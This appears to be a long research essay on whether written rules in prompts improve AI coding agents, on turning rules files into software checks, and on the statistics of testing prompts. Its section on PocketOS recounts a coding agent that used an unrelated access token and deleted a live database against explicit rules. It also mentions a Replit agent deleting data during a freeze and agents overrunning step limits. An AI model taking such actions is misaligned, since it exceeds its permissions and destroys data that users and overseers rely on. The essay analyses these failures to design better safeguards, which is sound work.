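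The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 percentage points from the new rules under both arrangements, while three open models kept only about 38% of their gain when the arrangement changed. Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet only once per task, so its result is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a stronger model may be better at finding the rules it needs, which would not mean that it no longer needs them.

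Anthropic seems to accept the distinction in practice. It advises developers to keep CLAUDE.md short and to use most of it for oddities of the project that the model could not easily discover. It gives the short system prompt only to its most advanced models, while older ones still get the full version. That policy fits the theory, but Anthropic has not published scores for an older model with the short prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old rules ever helped.

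### The same prompt on weaker and stronger models

A direct test is to give weaker and stronger models the same written rules and measure the difference in the rules' effect, called the interaction. If stronger models need fewer rules, the rules should help them less than they help weaker models.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found this pattern in school mathematics. Each OpenAI model answered the problems under three conditions: the question alone, a request to think step by step, and a step-by-step prompt with strict rules. Under these rules, the model was to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not outside common sense. The first three columns show accuracy on samples of 100 problems.

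| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5, all 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Compared with plain step-by-step prompting, the rules raised GPT-4o's score by four points and lowered GPT-5's by two, a six-point difference in effect. With one run per problem, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points if the samples are independent, so chance could explain it. GPT-5's loss on the full set is better established, since it got 31 more problems wrong with the rules than with step-by-step prompting. But the rules did no worse than the bare question, so Khan's description of them as "handcuffs" is fair only in comparison with step-by-step prompting.

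The errors fit the theory. In one problem, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. The strict rules' ban on common sense had helped GPT-4o avoid unjustified assumptions, but it led GPT-5 to treat "at the same price" as ambiguous and give no total. However, these were short answers without tools, and a ban on common sense is an unusually bad rule for a model capable of using it.

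Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, found that whether newer models benefit less from prompting aids depends on the model family. They asked pairs of older and newer models to write Python functions, with and without aids such as worked examples. Examples increased the number of correct functions by about 10% for GPT-3.5 but only 3% for GPT-4o. Among Alibaba's small Qwen models, the newer one benefited more, as examples reduced the number by about 6% for Qwen2 and increased it by 2% for Qwen2.5. The differences amount to a handful of functions out of 195, and all the models are now old.

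In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested a behavioural code in agents that worked with simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. They studied 1,200 runs by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and wrote ten rules to prevent its failures, such as never leaking confidential information and processing every item, not just the first few. They then gave the same rules to stronger models. In one harness, with both the rules and skills documenting the services, the five best models completed 53–63% of ordinary tasks and had unsafe action rates of 7–23%. The models that completed more tasks were not consistently safer, so greater ability alone is not a reason to drop safety rules.

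Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only either with both the rules and the skills or with neither, so any improvement could have come from the rules or the skills. Developers need to separate the two effects to decide which rules to delete. A rule may have no effect on a strong model because a skill already supplies the same help, in which case a developer could remove the rule. A weak model may show no effect because it can't apply the rule.

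Larger changes to the harness give mixed results. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the gap between coding-agent frameworks on SWE-bench Verified narrowed from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the design of the agent loop, but found otherwise. On the easier of two sets of general-assistant tasks, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap between the best and worst designs. On the harder set, the gap was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the largest in the study, and six for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap.

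These comparisons vary tools and control code as well as prompts, so they are indirect evidence about rules. They suggest a better version of the theory, in which the benefit depends on how many correctable errors a model still makes on the task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reached that conclusion from 72 runs in which strong models built harnesses for other models. The harnesses helped less as the recipient models improved, and could disturb behaviour that was already correct. If so, a strong model needs little guidance for easy work but may still benefit from it near the limit of its ability.

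Project facts differ from advice about how to work because better training cannot teach a model the name of a file in a private project. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same families in 12 pairings, and found no significant difference in how much adding a rule that named a command, path or identifier raised compliance. One such rule told a note-taking agent to read a particular index file. Sixteen open models mentioned the file in none of 80 answers without the rule and in 43 of 80 with it.

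### New models bring new habits

OpenAI's recent guides do not neatly fit the theory's prediction that each generation should need less correction than the last. GPT-5.6 could be proactive and persistent, so the company suggested a short policy on which actions need approval. It warned that repeating "ask first" could make the model request permission for safe, expected steps. *Using GPT-6*, its guide to the next generation, described a model more likely to stop and ask, and recommended several paragraphs telling it to carry on.

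OpenAI's advice on testing has reversed too. In its long prompt for GPT-4.1, OpenAI told the model to test its code many times. GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes more than necessary, so OpenAI suggests telling it to repeat or broaden tests only when there is a reason. An old rule requiring more tests would make this excess worse. OpenAI also advises developers to reconsider instructions to be concise when they use GPT-6.2, because that model is already more concise by default.

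The rules that remain also matter more when a model follows instructions better. GPT-6 Astra handles long instructions better than its predecessors, but it is more sensitive to the contents of skills and AGENTS.md files, and an unclear line in one of them can make it pause early. OpenAI recommends checking these files for conflicts and adding a rule that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's.

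A live experiment with GPT-5.5 is also evidence against treating length as the main problem. The VS Code team (2026) worked with OpenAI to test two additions to the code editor's system prompt over two weeks, each on a quarter of the model's agent traffic. One was a short reminder to search less before acting. The other was a longer procedure that told the agent to form a testable hypothesis, make a small edit and immediately run a quick check. The longer procedure was fairly detailed process guidance, which OpenAI generally advises against for this model.

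The longer prompt cut the median time to the first edit by 5.7%, against 2.9% for the reminder, and the average number of tool calls by 8.5%, against 3.2%. The share of the agent's code that survived for ten minutes fell by 0.41 percentage points, a result barely significant at the 5% level, while the share that survived to a commit did not change significantly. The team made the longer prompt the default for GPT-5.5. These measures do not show whether the agent finished more tasks, but the experiment showed that a longer set of rules can still improve how a recent model works.

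## The case that written rules advise and outside checks enforce

The longer prompt in the VS Code experiment changed GPT-5.5's behaviour on average. People who regard written rules as advice argue that a prompt can never do more than that. A language model samples each action from probabilities that depend on the text in its context. A rule in the system prompt changes these probabilities, but the agent can still do anything its tools and permissions allow. Repeating the rule during a run may help, but it also only changes the probabilities.

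On this view, developers should use software to enforce any rule that must always hold, usually through tests, linters (programs that flag forbidden patterns in code), permissions and step limits. After a coding agent deleted the database of Jer Crane's company in April 2026, Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

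### Which rules a program can check

A program can check some part of every line in the invented four-line code, but rarely the whole of it.

| Rule | What a program can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep working until the task is done | Continue the run while tests fail, up to a step limit | Whether the tests cover the whole task |
| 2. Write a plan before the first change | Block edits until a plan exists | Whether the plan is any good |
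| 3. Claim success only with evidence | Require a passing test run after the last edit | Whether the report claims more than the tests cover |
| 4. Ask before deleting anything | Hold a deletion until a person approves it | Whether the deletion is a good idea |

Line 4 is the easiest to enforce because it names an action. The harness receives each tool call before running it, so it can pause a deletion and ask the user. The developer can also run the agent under an account without permission to delete. Each of the other three lines combines a step a program can detect with a standard it can't assess.

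Enforcement also takes away the model's discretion. The earlier formula for a rule's effect was f(r − m), where f is the share of cases in which the model follows the rule. A hard check sets f to 1. That suits a rule that is always right, such as a ban on deleting customer data without approval. If a rule is right only 90% of the time, a hard check forces the wrong action in the other 10% of cases, some of which the model might have handled correctly.

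### Turning a rules file into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a system that converts a rules file into checks that run while the agent works:

1. The system splits the file by its headings, and a language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. The model sorts the rules into those about commands, patterns in the code, the structure of the project, and design principles that need judgement.
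3. Claude Code writes a short program to check each rule, except for the design principles, for which it writes instructions for a reviewing model.
4. During the run, the system blocks forbidden commands and reports other violations to the agent. The reviewing model can only issue warnings.

VS Code's rules file shows the difference between these types. It forbids the command `npm run compile`, and ContextCov can block that command before it runs and point the agent to the approved procedure. The file also forbids code in one component from using another component's storage keys to change that component. Applying this rule requires judging what counts as a storage key and which component owns it, so ContextCov leaves it to the reviewing model.

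Sharma tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues from SWE-bench, using GPT-5.2 in the OpenCode agent. The agent had the rules file in its context in all three arms. The first arm added nothing else, the second added criticism from another model, and the third added the results of ContextCov's checks.

| Arm | Final patches with no violation | Tasks solved | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
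| Rules file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 s |
| Rules file and a model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 s |
| Rules file and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 s |

In the compliance figures, a patch fails if it breaks even one rule. All the violations that remained with ContextCov involved patterns in the code. ContextCov can block a command, but it can only report a bad pattern and rely on the agent to fix it.

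The 21-point gap probably overstates the benefit, because the same checks both guided the agent and scored it. Human reviewers examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real. An agent guided by the checks would have gained credit for following a mistaken one, while the agent with only the rules file could not know how the checks applied the rules.

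ContextCov's agent also had up to five rounds to correct its work, while the agent with only the rules file had none. Extra rounds alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because the agent that received a model's criticism also had up to five rounds and ended with more violations. However, that criticism seems to have been mostly about matters the checks did not cover.

The choice of rules may have helped too. The projects had no rules files suited to the old issues, so Sharma used a language model to write them from contribution guides, linter settings and test configurations. Much of that material is rules that programs already check. Only 93 of ContextCov's 788 checks needed a model's judgement, and the share would probably be higher for a file whose rules were mainly about conduct.

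The checks did not impair the agent's programming. With them, it solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the rules file alone, and failed nine that it had solved. The difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.031), though Sharma did not adjust for making three such comparisons. However, 109 of the 265 patches with no violations failed the project's tests.

### Step limits in the prompt and in the loop

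A program can easily enforce a step limit by counting steps. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared limits in the prompt with limits in the harness while agents translated a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In 11 of their 14 runs, one agent wrote the translations and another reviewed them.

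Eight of these runs used CodeScribe, a harness whose code capped the number of iterations. An iteration was one call to the model and any tool calls that followed. The other three runs used Claude Code, with the limits written in the prompt. The writing agents in Claude Code frequently exceeded their limit, and one reached 67 iterations when its limit was 30. No agent in CodeScribe exceeded its limit.

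CodeScribe's perfect record was certain in advance, because its software ends the agent's turn at the limit. The frequent overruns in Claude Code are more informative, but the two systems differed in several other ways:

- CodeScribe allowed only listed shell commands, while Claude Code's agents had an unrestricted shell.
- When CodeScribe rejected a tool call, it returned an error that the agent could use to correct itself. The prompted agents received no such feedback.
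- CodeScribe gave the reviewer a record of the writer's tool calls. In Claude Code, the writer reported its own actions.
- One Claude Code run used notes that the software had saved during an earlier run.

CodeScribe also added the iteration number and the remaining budget to the agent's context at each step. An agent in Claude Code may have had to keep its own count, so miscounting could have caused some of the overruns. The comparison would be fairer if the Claude Code agent were given a running count along with the limit in its prompt.

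The built-in limits did not clearly lead to more finished work. With the model Opus 5, CodeScribe completed 12 to 15 files per run at about $1 per file, while Claude Code completed 13 files in one run at $1.88 per file and 15 in another at $1.18. With the cheaper Sonnet 5, both systems completed three files per run, but CodeScribe cost about $2 per file and Claude Code $1.12 in its only run. Sonnet's shell commands failed more often, and each command that CodeScribe rejected used up an iteration. Strict limits can therefore be expensive with a model whose commands are often rejected.

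### The deleted database at PocketOS

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the volume belonged to the live system.

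Crane says that Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules both contained safety instructions. The wording Crane published comes from the agent's later explanation of its actions. In it, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the purpose of that rule more clearly than its wording. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

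News reports called this message a confession, but Live Science cautions that AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ignored the rules. It is still reasonable evidence of what the rules were, since Crane found it consistent with them.

The failures outside the model are better documented. The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane says PocketOS created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could have created a more limited token. Abdelwahab says they could, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

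Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, erased them immediately. PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost track of recent reservations. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane and the company both confirmed to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway then announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

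The delay protects a customer whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume, so nobody has to predict it. Crane called for similar protections, including approvals that an agent cannot give itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the original data.

Replit also changed its software after its agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

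These incidents prove that a written prohibition can fail, with serious results. They don't show how often this happens, because no one has counted the agents that faced a similar problem, followed their rules and never made the news.

### Where written rules still matter

Defenders of written codes reply that many useful principles have no programmable test. OpenAI's advice to ask the user before significantly changing a task's scope is one example, because a program can't easily tell which changes are significant. Developers can sometimes require human approval instead. In the translation project, for instance, agents could not begin a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for review, and only a person could record an approval. This can enforce a decision that no program could make, but it takes reviewers' time.

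A check can also pass when the work has not achieved its purpose. One Fortran file in the translation project defined four levels of numerical precision. Two of the three CodeScribe runs with Opus 5 turned them into C++ number types, while the third and all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol turned them into plain integers. Dhruv and colleagues report that both versions passed every benchmark because the rest of the translated code never used the definitions. Later code that used the integers as types would not have worked.

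A written code may also influence actions that no check covers. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and placed a software gate in front of a simulated service that three of them used. The agents attempted a forbidden action in only 5 of 90 gated runs, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Dhuri concluded that "the file acted as advice", but the study had too few runs to show whether the file reduced the attempts.

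One secondary result suggests that the rules file may have affected behaviour. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the project, and the token reached the service each time. The gate presumably let these requests through because it blocked only particular destinations. With the file, the agent tried to use a found token in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that request. Written rules can also make an agent perform much worse. Codex followed a rule in the file that conflicted with its tasks, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

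Rules and checks can work together. If an agent attempts a harmful action in a share p of runs, and a check stops a share c of the attempts, the harm occurs in

p(1 − c)

of runs. With one attempt per 1,000 runs and a check that stops 99% of them, that is one run in 100,000. A written rule that halved the attempts would reduce it to one in 200,000, provided that it discouraged the attempts the check misses as much as those it stops. Where a permission makes the action impossible, c is 1 and the rule adds no protection, though it may save the agent some wasted steps. For an action that nobody thought to check, c is 0, so any protection has to come from the written rule or the model's training.

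## How a test separates the prompt's effect from the model's ability

An agent that follows its prompt and finishes its task might have behaved the same way without the prompt. To learn whether a rule reduces harmful attempts or helps an agent finish more work, researchers have to run the same agent with and without the rule and compare the results. Several common mistakes can make this comparison show a false effect or miss a real one.

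### Changing only the text

Suppose a developer wants to test the invented four-line code. Each arm, or condition, of the experiment should use the same model version, harness, tools, tasks and budget, so that only the prompt text differs.

Experimenters often fail to control which model or software version they test. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used the same version of Claude Code to test Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 needed a newer version, so any difference between it and the other models could have come from the model or from the software. In Dhuri's test of a rules file, the command that started Codex didn't name a model, so the agent ran on its default model instead of the one in the registered plan.

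The harness can also change a model's behaviour. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents requests that contradicted the project's documentation. Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode. The samples are small, but the difference is a good reason to test the behavioural code and the baseline in the same harness.

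An error in Dhuri's run script introduced a second difference between the arms. Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the software gate. The script ran those two arms only with the gate, and the neutral-file arm only without it. Dhuri could still count how often agents attempted a forbidden request, but not how often the rules file alone would have prevented one from succeeding.

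### What each arm rules out

With only two arms, the developer can measure the total effect of adding the code. Further arms help to explain that effect.

| Arm | Text in the prompt | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No code | Nothing added | The agent would have done as well anyway |
| The code | The four rules | |
| Neutral text | Text of equal length with no advice about the work | Any added text would have helped |
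| Shuffled or irrelevant rules | The same sentences in random order, or rules for another kind of project | Anything resembling a rules file would have helped |
| One rule removed | The code without one of its lines | The other lines did all the work |

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows why the neutral arm matters. The researchers tested whether telling a coding agent its token budget helps it repair short programs. An open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted 136 tasks four times in each arm. The harness enforced the same budget in all three arms below.

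| Sentence added to the system prompt | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| The size of the budget | 57.9% |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | 60.7% |

The budget sentence raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points compared with no sentence (p = 0.014), but lowered it by 2.8 points compared with the neutral sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the neutral sentence as a comparison, the researchers would probably have concluded that agents benefit from knowing their budget.

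The neutral sentence also kept the amount of text equal, which mattered because the budget was only 1,532 tokens and included the tokens the model read. But it described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations", which may have changed how the model worked. Nabi and colleagues tested only one neutral wording, so they could not rule this out.

Neutral text should also resemble the real text in form. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of feedback to small code models, used neutral text with the same number of bullet points as the real feedback. A program checked that the neutral bullets contained no function names or other details of the task. The two texts still differed in exact length and vocabulary.

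An agent might also work more carefully just because its prompt contains rules, regardless of their content. Zhang and colleagues tested this with randomly chosen public rules files, rules for the wrong kind of software, and a popular set of rules with its sentences shuffled. These arms also have weaknesses, because a random file may contain good advice such as "run the tests", and a shuffled sentence still states its rule. If agents do as well in these arms as with the code, the careful selection and order of the code's rules probably did not matter, but some of the individual rules may have.

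İşcan (*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, 2026) built up a prompt one component at a time. The full prompt told a model to treat its program as a conjecture and try to refute it, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for scientific theories. One arm had only the section headings, the next added a numbered procedure, and another added a formula for the severity of a test. İşcan also wrote an opposite version that told the model to look for confirmation. But only four of the seven arms went through the full set of programming tests, so the value of the intermediate steps remains unknown.

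Removing one rule at a time is the natural way to find out which rules in an existing code are useful, but it can underrate a rule that overlaps with another. If two rules both lead the agent to run the tests, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both does harm. Testing many rules also makes false alarms more likely. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules in turn. If all 18 were useless and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance (1 − 0.95^18) that at least one rule would appear significant at the 5% level.

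### Hidden tests, blind scoring and plans made in advance

The agent shouldn't be able to read the tests that decide its score, because it could then write code that passes them without solving the problem. Dhuri wrote the tests before any run, stored them where the agents had no access, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file so readers could confirm that nobody had changed it.

Programs can run such tests without any information about which arm produced the work. People who grade an agent's messages should not know the arm either, since they may read an ambiguous report more generously if they expect the behavioural code to help. Dhuri replaced the names of the agent, project and arm with random labels. Even so, 21 of the 687 messages mentioned the rules file, and 17 of those came from the arm that had the real rules. Removing these mentions before grading would have hidden the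 arm better.

Researchers should also publish their main measure, number of runs and analysis before they collect data, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise they can try several measures and report whichever favours the code. In an exploratory test on 18 tasks, Nabi and colleagues saw a 7.4-point benefit from announcing a very tight budget. They then ran a test on 136 tasks, in which the agent repaired 57.4% of programs both with the announcement and with no added sentence.

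The researchers had planned to base their main conclusion on a frontier model working on real software issues, but they had no money for it, so they used a smaller model and shorter tasks. They recorded this change in a dated amendment before running the new tasks. Readers can see what changed but have to trust the dates, because the researchers did not deposit the plan with an outside registry.

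### How many runs a test needs

A success rate measured on a few dozen tasks is very uncertain. For n independent tasks with a success rate of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

On 58 tasks at 50% success, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.25/58), or about 6.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63%. The difference between two independent arms of this size has a standard error of about 9.3 points. An agent given the code could therefore solve eight more tasks than one without it, a gain of nearly 14 points, and the result still wouldn't be good evidence that the code works.

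The earlier estimate of 2,800 runs for testing a shorter prompt came from a general formula. For an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a difference d at the 5% level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

independent runs. Detecting a change of 5 points from 50% takes about 1,570 runs per arm. A change of 10 points needs only about 390, because doubling the effect cuts the requirement to a quarter.

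Repeating a few tasks many times does not fully meet this requirement. Running 58 tasks 27 times each also gives about 1,570 runs, but it mostly makes the result more precise for those 58 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so after a few repeats, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones.

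Treating related observations as independent can make a result look much too precise. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The same problem arises when researchers count every function an agent writes in one session as a separate test of a rule. McMillan had 16,050 such observations from 1,650 sessions and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks. A simulation based on the study's data showed that 50 sessions per condition would detect a 15-point change in compliance at least 98% of the time.

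Some repetition is still necessary because identical runs give different results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, harness and sampling setting. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation.

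In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. With typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These estimates are for detecting a difference on the same 500 tasks, not for measuring how far it would extend to others.

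### McNemar's exact test

Comparing each task's results between the two arms makes better use of the data, because hard tasks are hard in both. If the two arms' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, pairing them halves the variance of the difference and therefore the number of tasks needed.

McNemar's exact test applies when each task is run once with the behavioural code and once without it. The test excludes tasks with the same result in both runs, then counts those that passed only with the code and those that passed only without it. If the code makes no difference, a task whose result changes is equally likely to change in either direction.

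When Zhang and colleagues compared random rules with no rules on 58 tasks, 12 tasks were helped and 4 hurt. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2^16 = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077.

Useless rules would therefore produce such a split about 8% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. This does not mean that the rules have a 92% chance of working. The result is also fragile, because if just one of the four harmed tasks had improved instead, the split would have been 13 to 3 and p would have been 0.021, below the threshold.

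With several runs per task, researchers can use a permutation test instead. Nabi and colleagues shuffled the arm labels among each task's runs 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one.

### Choosing the tasks

If the agent always solves a task in both arms of a test, or never solves it in either, that task adds nothing to the difference between the arms. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times on each of 32 test cases, with identical settings. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. A code could most easily change the results of those 16.

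This is why Zhang and colleagues ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice. Testing only these tasks saves a lot of money, but the results don't apply directly to the whole benchmark. A gain of 10 points on the 58 tasks would be a gain of only 1.2 points on all 500 if the other 442 were unaffected. Testing only the 58 would also miss occasional failures that a code caused on easy tasks.

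Selection makes the baseline unreliable as well. Suppose an agent solves certain tasks 90% of the time. In three screening runs, it has a 27% chance of solving any one of them only once or twice, so some of these easy tasks enter the selected set through bad luck. Their average screening score is 63%, but the agent solves them 90% of the time on new runs with the same prompt. A researcher who compared results under the behavioural code with the screening scores would wrongly attribute this 27-point rise to the code.

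Zhang and colleagues avoided that mistake by running the selected tasks again without rules. The new baseline was 50.0% in one experiment, with one run per task, and 60.3% in another, averaged over three runs. The first experiment compared seven sets of rules with the 50.0% baseline, so one unlucky set of baseline runs could have made all seven look helpful. Running the baseline more times than each set of rules would have reduced this risk with little extra computing.

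### Measuring compliance separately from ability

Researchers should measure compliance as well as task completion, both with and without the rule being tested. If an agent runs the tests 85% of the time without a rule telling it to and 90% of the time with one, the rule accounts for only five percentage points of the 90% compliance rate.

McMillan avoided this difficulty by testing a rule that no agent follows by accident, which was to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. Writing it takes no skill, so a missing comment reflects a failure to follow the rule rather than a lack of ability. However, the result may not apply to rules that require judgement, such as stopping to ask before a significant change.

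Measuring both compliance and task completion makes a disappointing result easier to interpret. If an agent follows a new rule more often but finishes no more tasks, it probably didn't need the rule for that work. If neither measure changes, the rule may still be a good one that the agent ignored. If completion rises but compliance doesn't, the cause is probably something other than the rule's content, and the neutral arm can help check this.

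### Crossing prompts with models

The size of an interaction, the difference between a code's effects on a weak and a strong model, depends on the scale of measurement. In this invented case, the code helps the weak model much more:

| Model | Without the code | With the code | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 55% | +15 | +0.61 |
| Strong | 80% | 82% | +2 | +0.13 |

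The strong model could have gained at most 20 points, while the weak one could have gained up to 60. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, help adjust for this difference in room to improve. The code's effect in log-odds is still smaller for the strong model, so the lack of room does not fully explain the difference between the models.

Percentage points and log-odds can give different comparisons of the same effects. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points and a rise from 90% to 93% is only 3, but both are about 0.4 in log-odds. Points matter more to a developer deciding whether the code justifies the tokens it uses, while log-odds are usually better for testing whether a stronger model responds less to the same text. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

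Detecting a 5-point interaction when success rates are near 50% takes about 3,140 runs in each of the four combinations, or four times as many runs in total as a simple test of a 5-point effect. Interactions are impossible to measure if the tasks are too easy. İşcan predicted that the Popperian prompt would raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by at least five points, but the model already solved 95.1% of the problems without it, so the largest possible gain was 4.9 points.

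### Removing the policy in τ-bench

Researchers can also start with a complete prompt and remove the rules. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, which was the agent's whole system prompt, and kept the same tools and tasks.

| Model | Shop, with policy → without | Airline, with policy → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 56.8% | 33.2% → 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% → 14.5% | 10.8% → 9.6% |

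GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, but their results are a reason not to assume that the interaction between prompt and ability runs in only one direction. Removing the document lowered GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks by 22.4 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.2. GPT-3.5 had at most 10.8 points to lose, but the difference is also large in log-odds (1.41 against 0.13). Apparently GPT-4o could use some of the complicated airline rules, while GPT-3.5 could hardly use them. In the shop tasks, where the rules were closer to common sense, both models did nearly as well without the document.

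This ablation does not isolate the effect of rules of conduct, because the airline policy it removed also contained facts the agent needed to reach the correct result, such as baggage allowances for different classes of passenger. The tools also enforced some restrictions in both arms, for example by rejecting a payment method that was not in the customer's profile. A sharper test would keep the facts and replace only the rules of conduct, such as getting the customer's confirmation, with neutral text. It would also need to check the conversations, since an agent can skip a confirmation without lowering its benchmark score.

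### Runs that obeyed and runs that did not

Pooling all the runs with the code and comparing those that followed a rule with those that broke it can make a useless rule look effective. Suppose an agent has 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, and succeeds in 90% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard runs whether or not it follows the rule. If it follows the rule in 80 of the easy runs but only 20 of the hard ones, then 78% of the runs that followed the rule succeed, against 42% of those that broke it. The 36-point gap arises only because the agent followed the rule more often on easy tasks.

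Compliance does vary this much between tasks. McMillan found a gap of 26.2 percentage points between changing an existing sidebar and building a new page, two tasks that involved similar numbers of functions. Comparing runs within each task, as Guo and colleagues did with their transferable rules, removes differences in difficulty. But an agent that gets stuck may still run out of budget before it would have tested its work. It is then counted as having broken the rule, even though its failure led to the violation rather than resulting from it.

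A test should compare all the runs that received the code with all those that did not, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Medical researchers analyse drug trials the same way and call it intention-to-treat analysis. The experimenter decides which runs get the code, so difficulty and luck cannot influence the choice. Developers also want to know this result, because they can add a rule to the prompt but cannot make the agent follow it.

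In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), instructions to reason at greater length made several capable models do worse on questions whose uncertainty could not be expressed as known probabilities. The effect changed sign when the analysis used the number of reasoning steps the models actually wrote, which shows how misleading that comparison can be.

Researchers can estimate the effect of the behaviour itself from the assignment of prompts, using a method called instrumental variables. Suppose a rule raises the share of runs in which the agent tests its work from 40% to 70%, and raises the completion rate by 3 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 0.3 gives an estimated benefit of 10 points in the runs where the rule caused the testing. This works only if the rule affects completion through testing alone and never makes an agent test less. The effect of the neutral sentence in the budget experiment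 is a reason to doubt the first condition.

### Errors in the grader

Faulty scoring can spoil an otherwise careful test. If hidden tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 5% of wrong ones in both arms, a true gain of 5 points shrinks to 5 × (0.90 − 0.05), or 4.25 points, which is a tolerable loss. Error rates that differ between the arms are much worse, because they can create an effect or reverse one.

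In Dhuri's study, automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs in the agents' code, but a blind reading found that all 31 were false alarms. Without that reading, Dhuri might have reported fewer bugs with the rules file, because the checkers flagged 6 with it and 11 without it.

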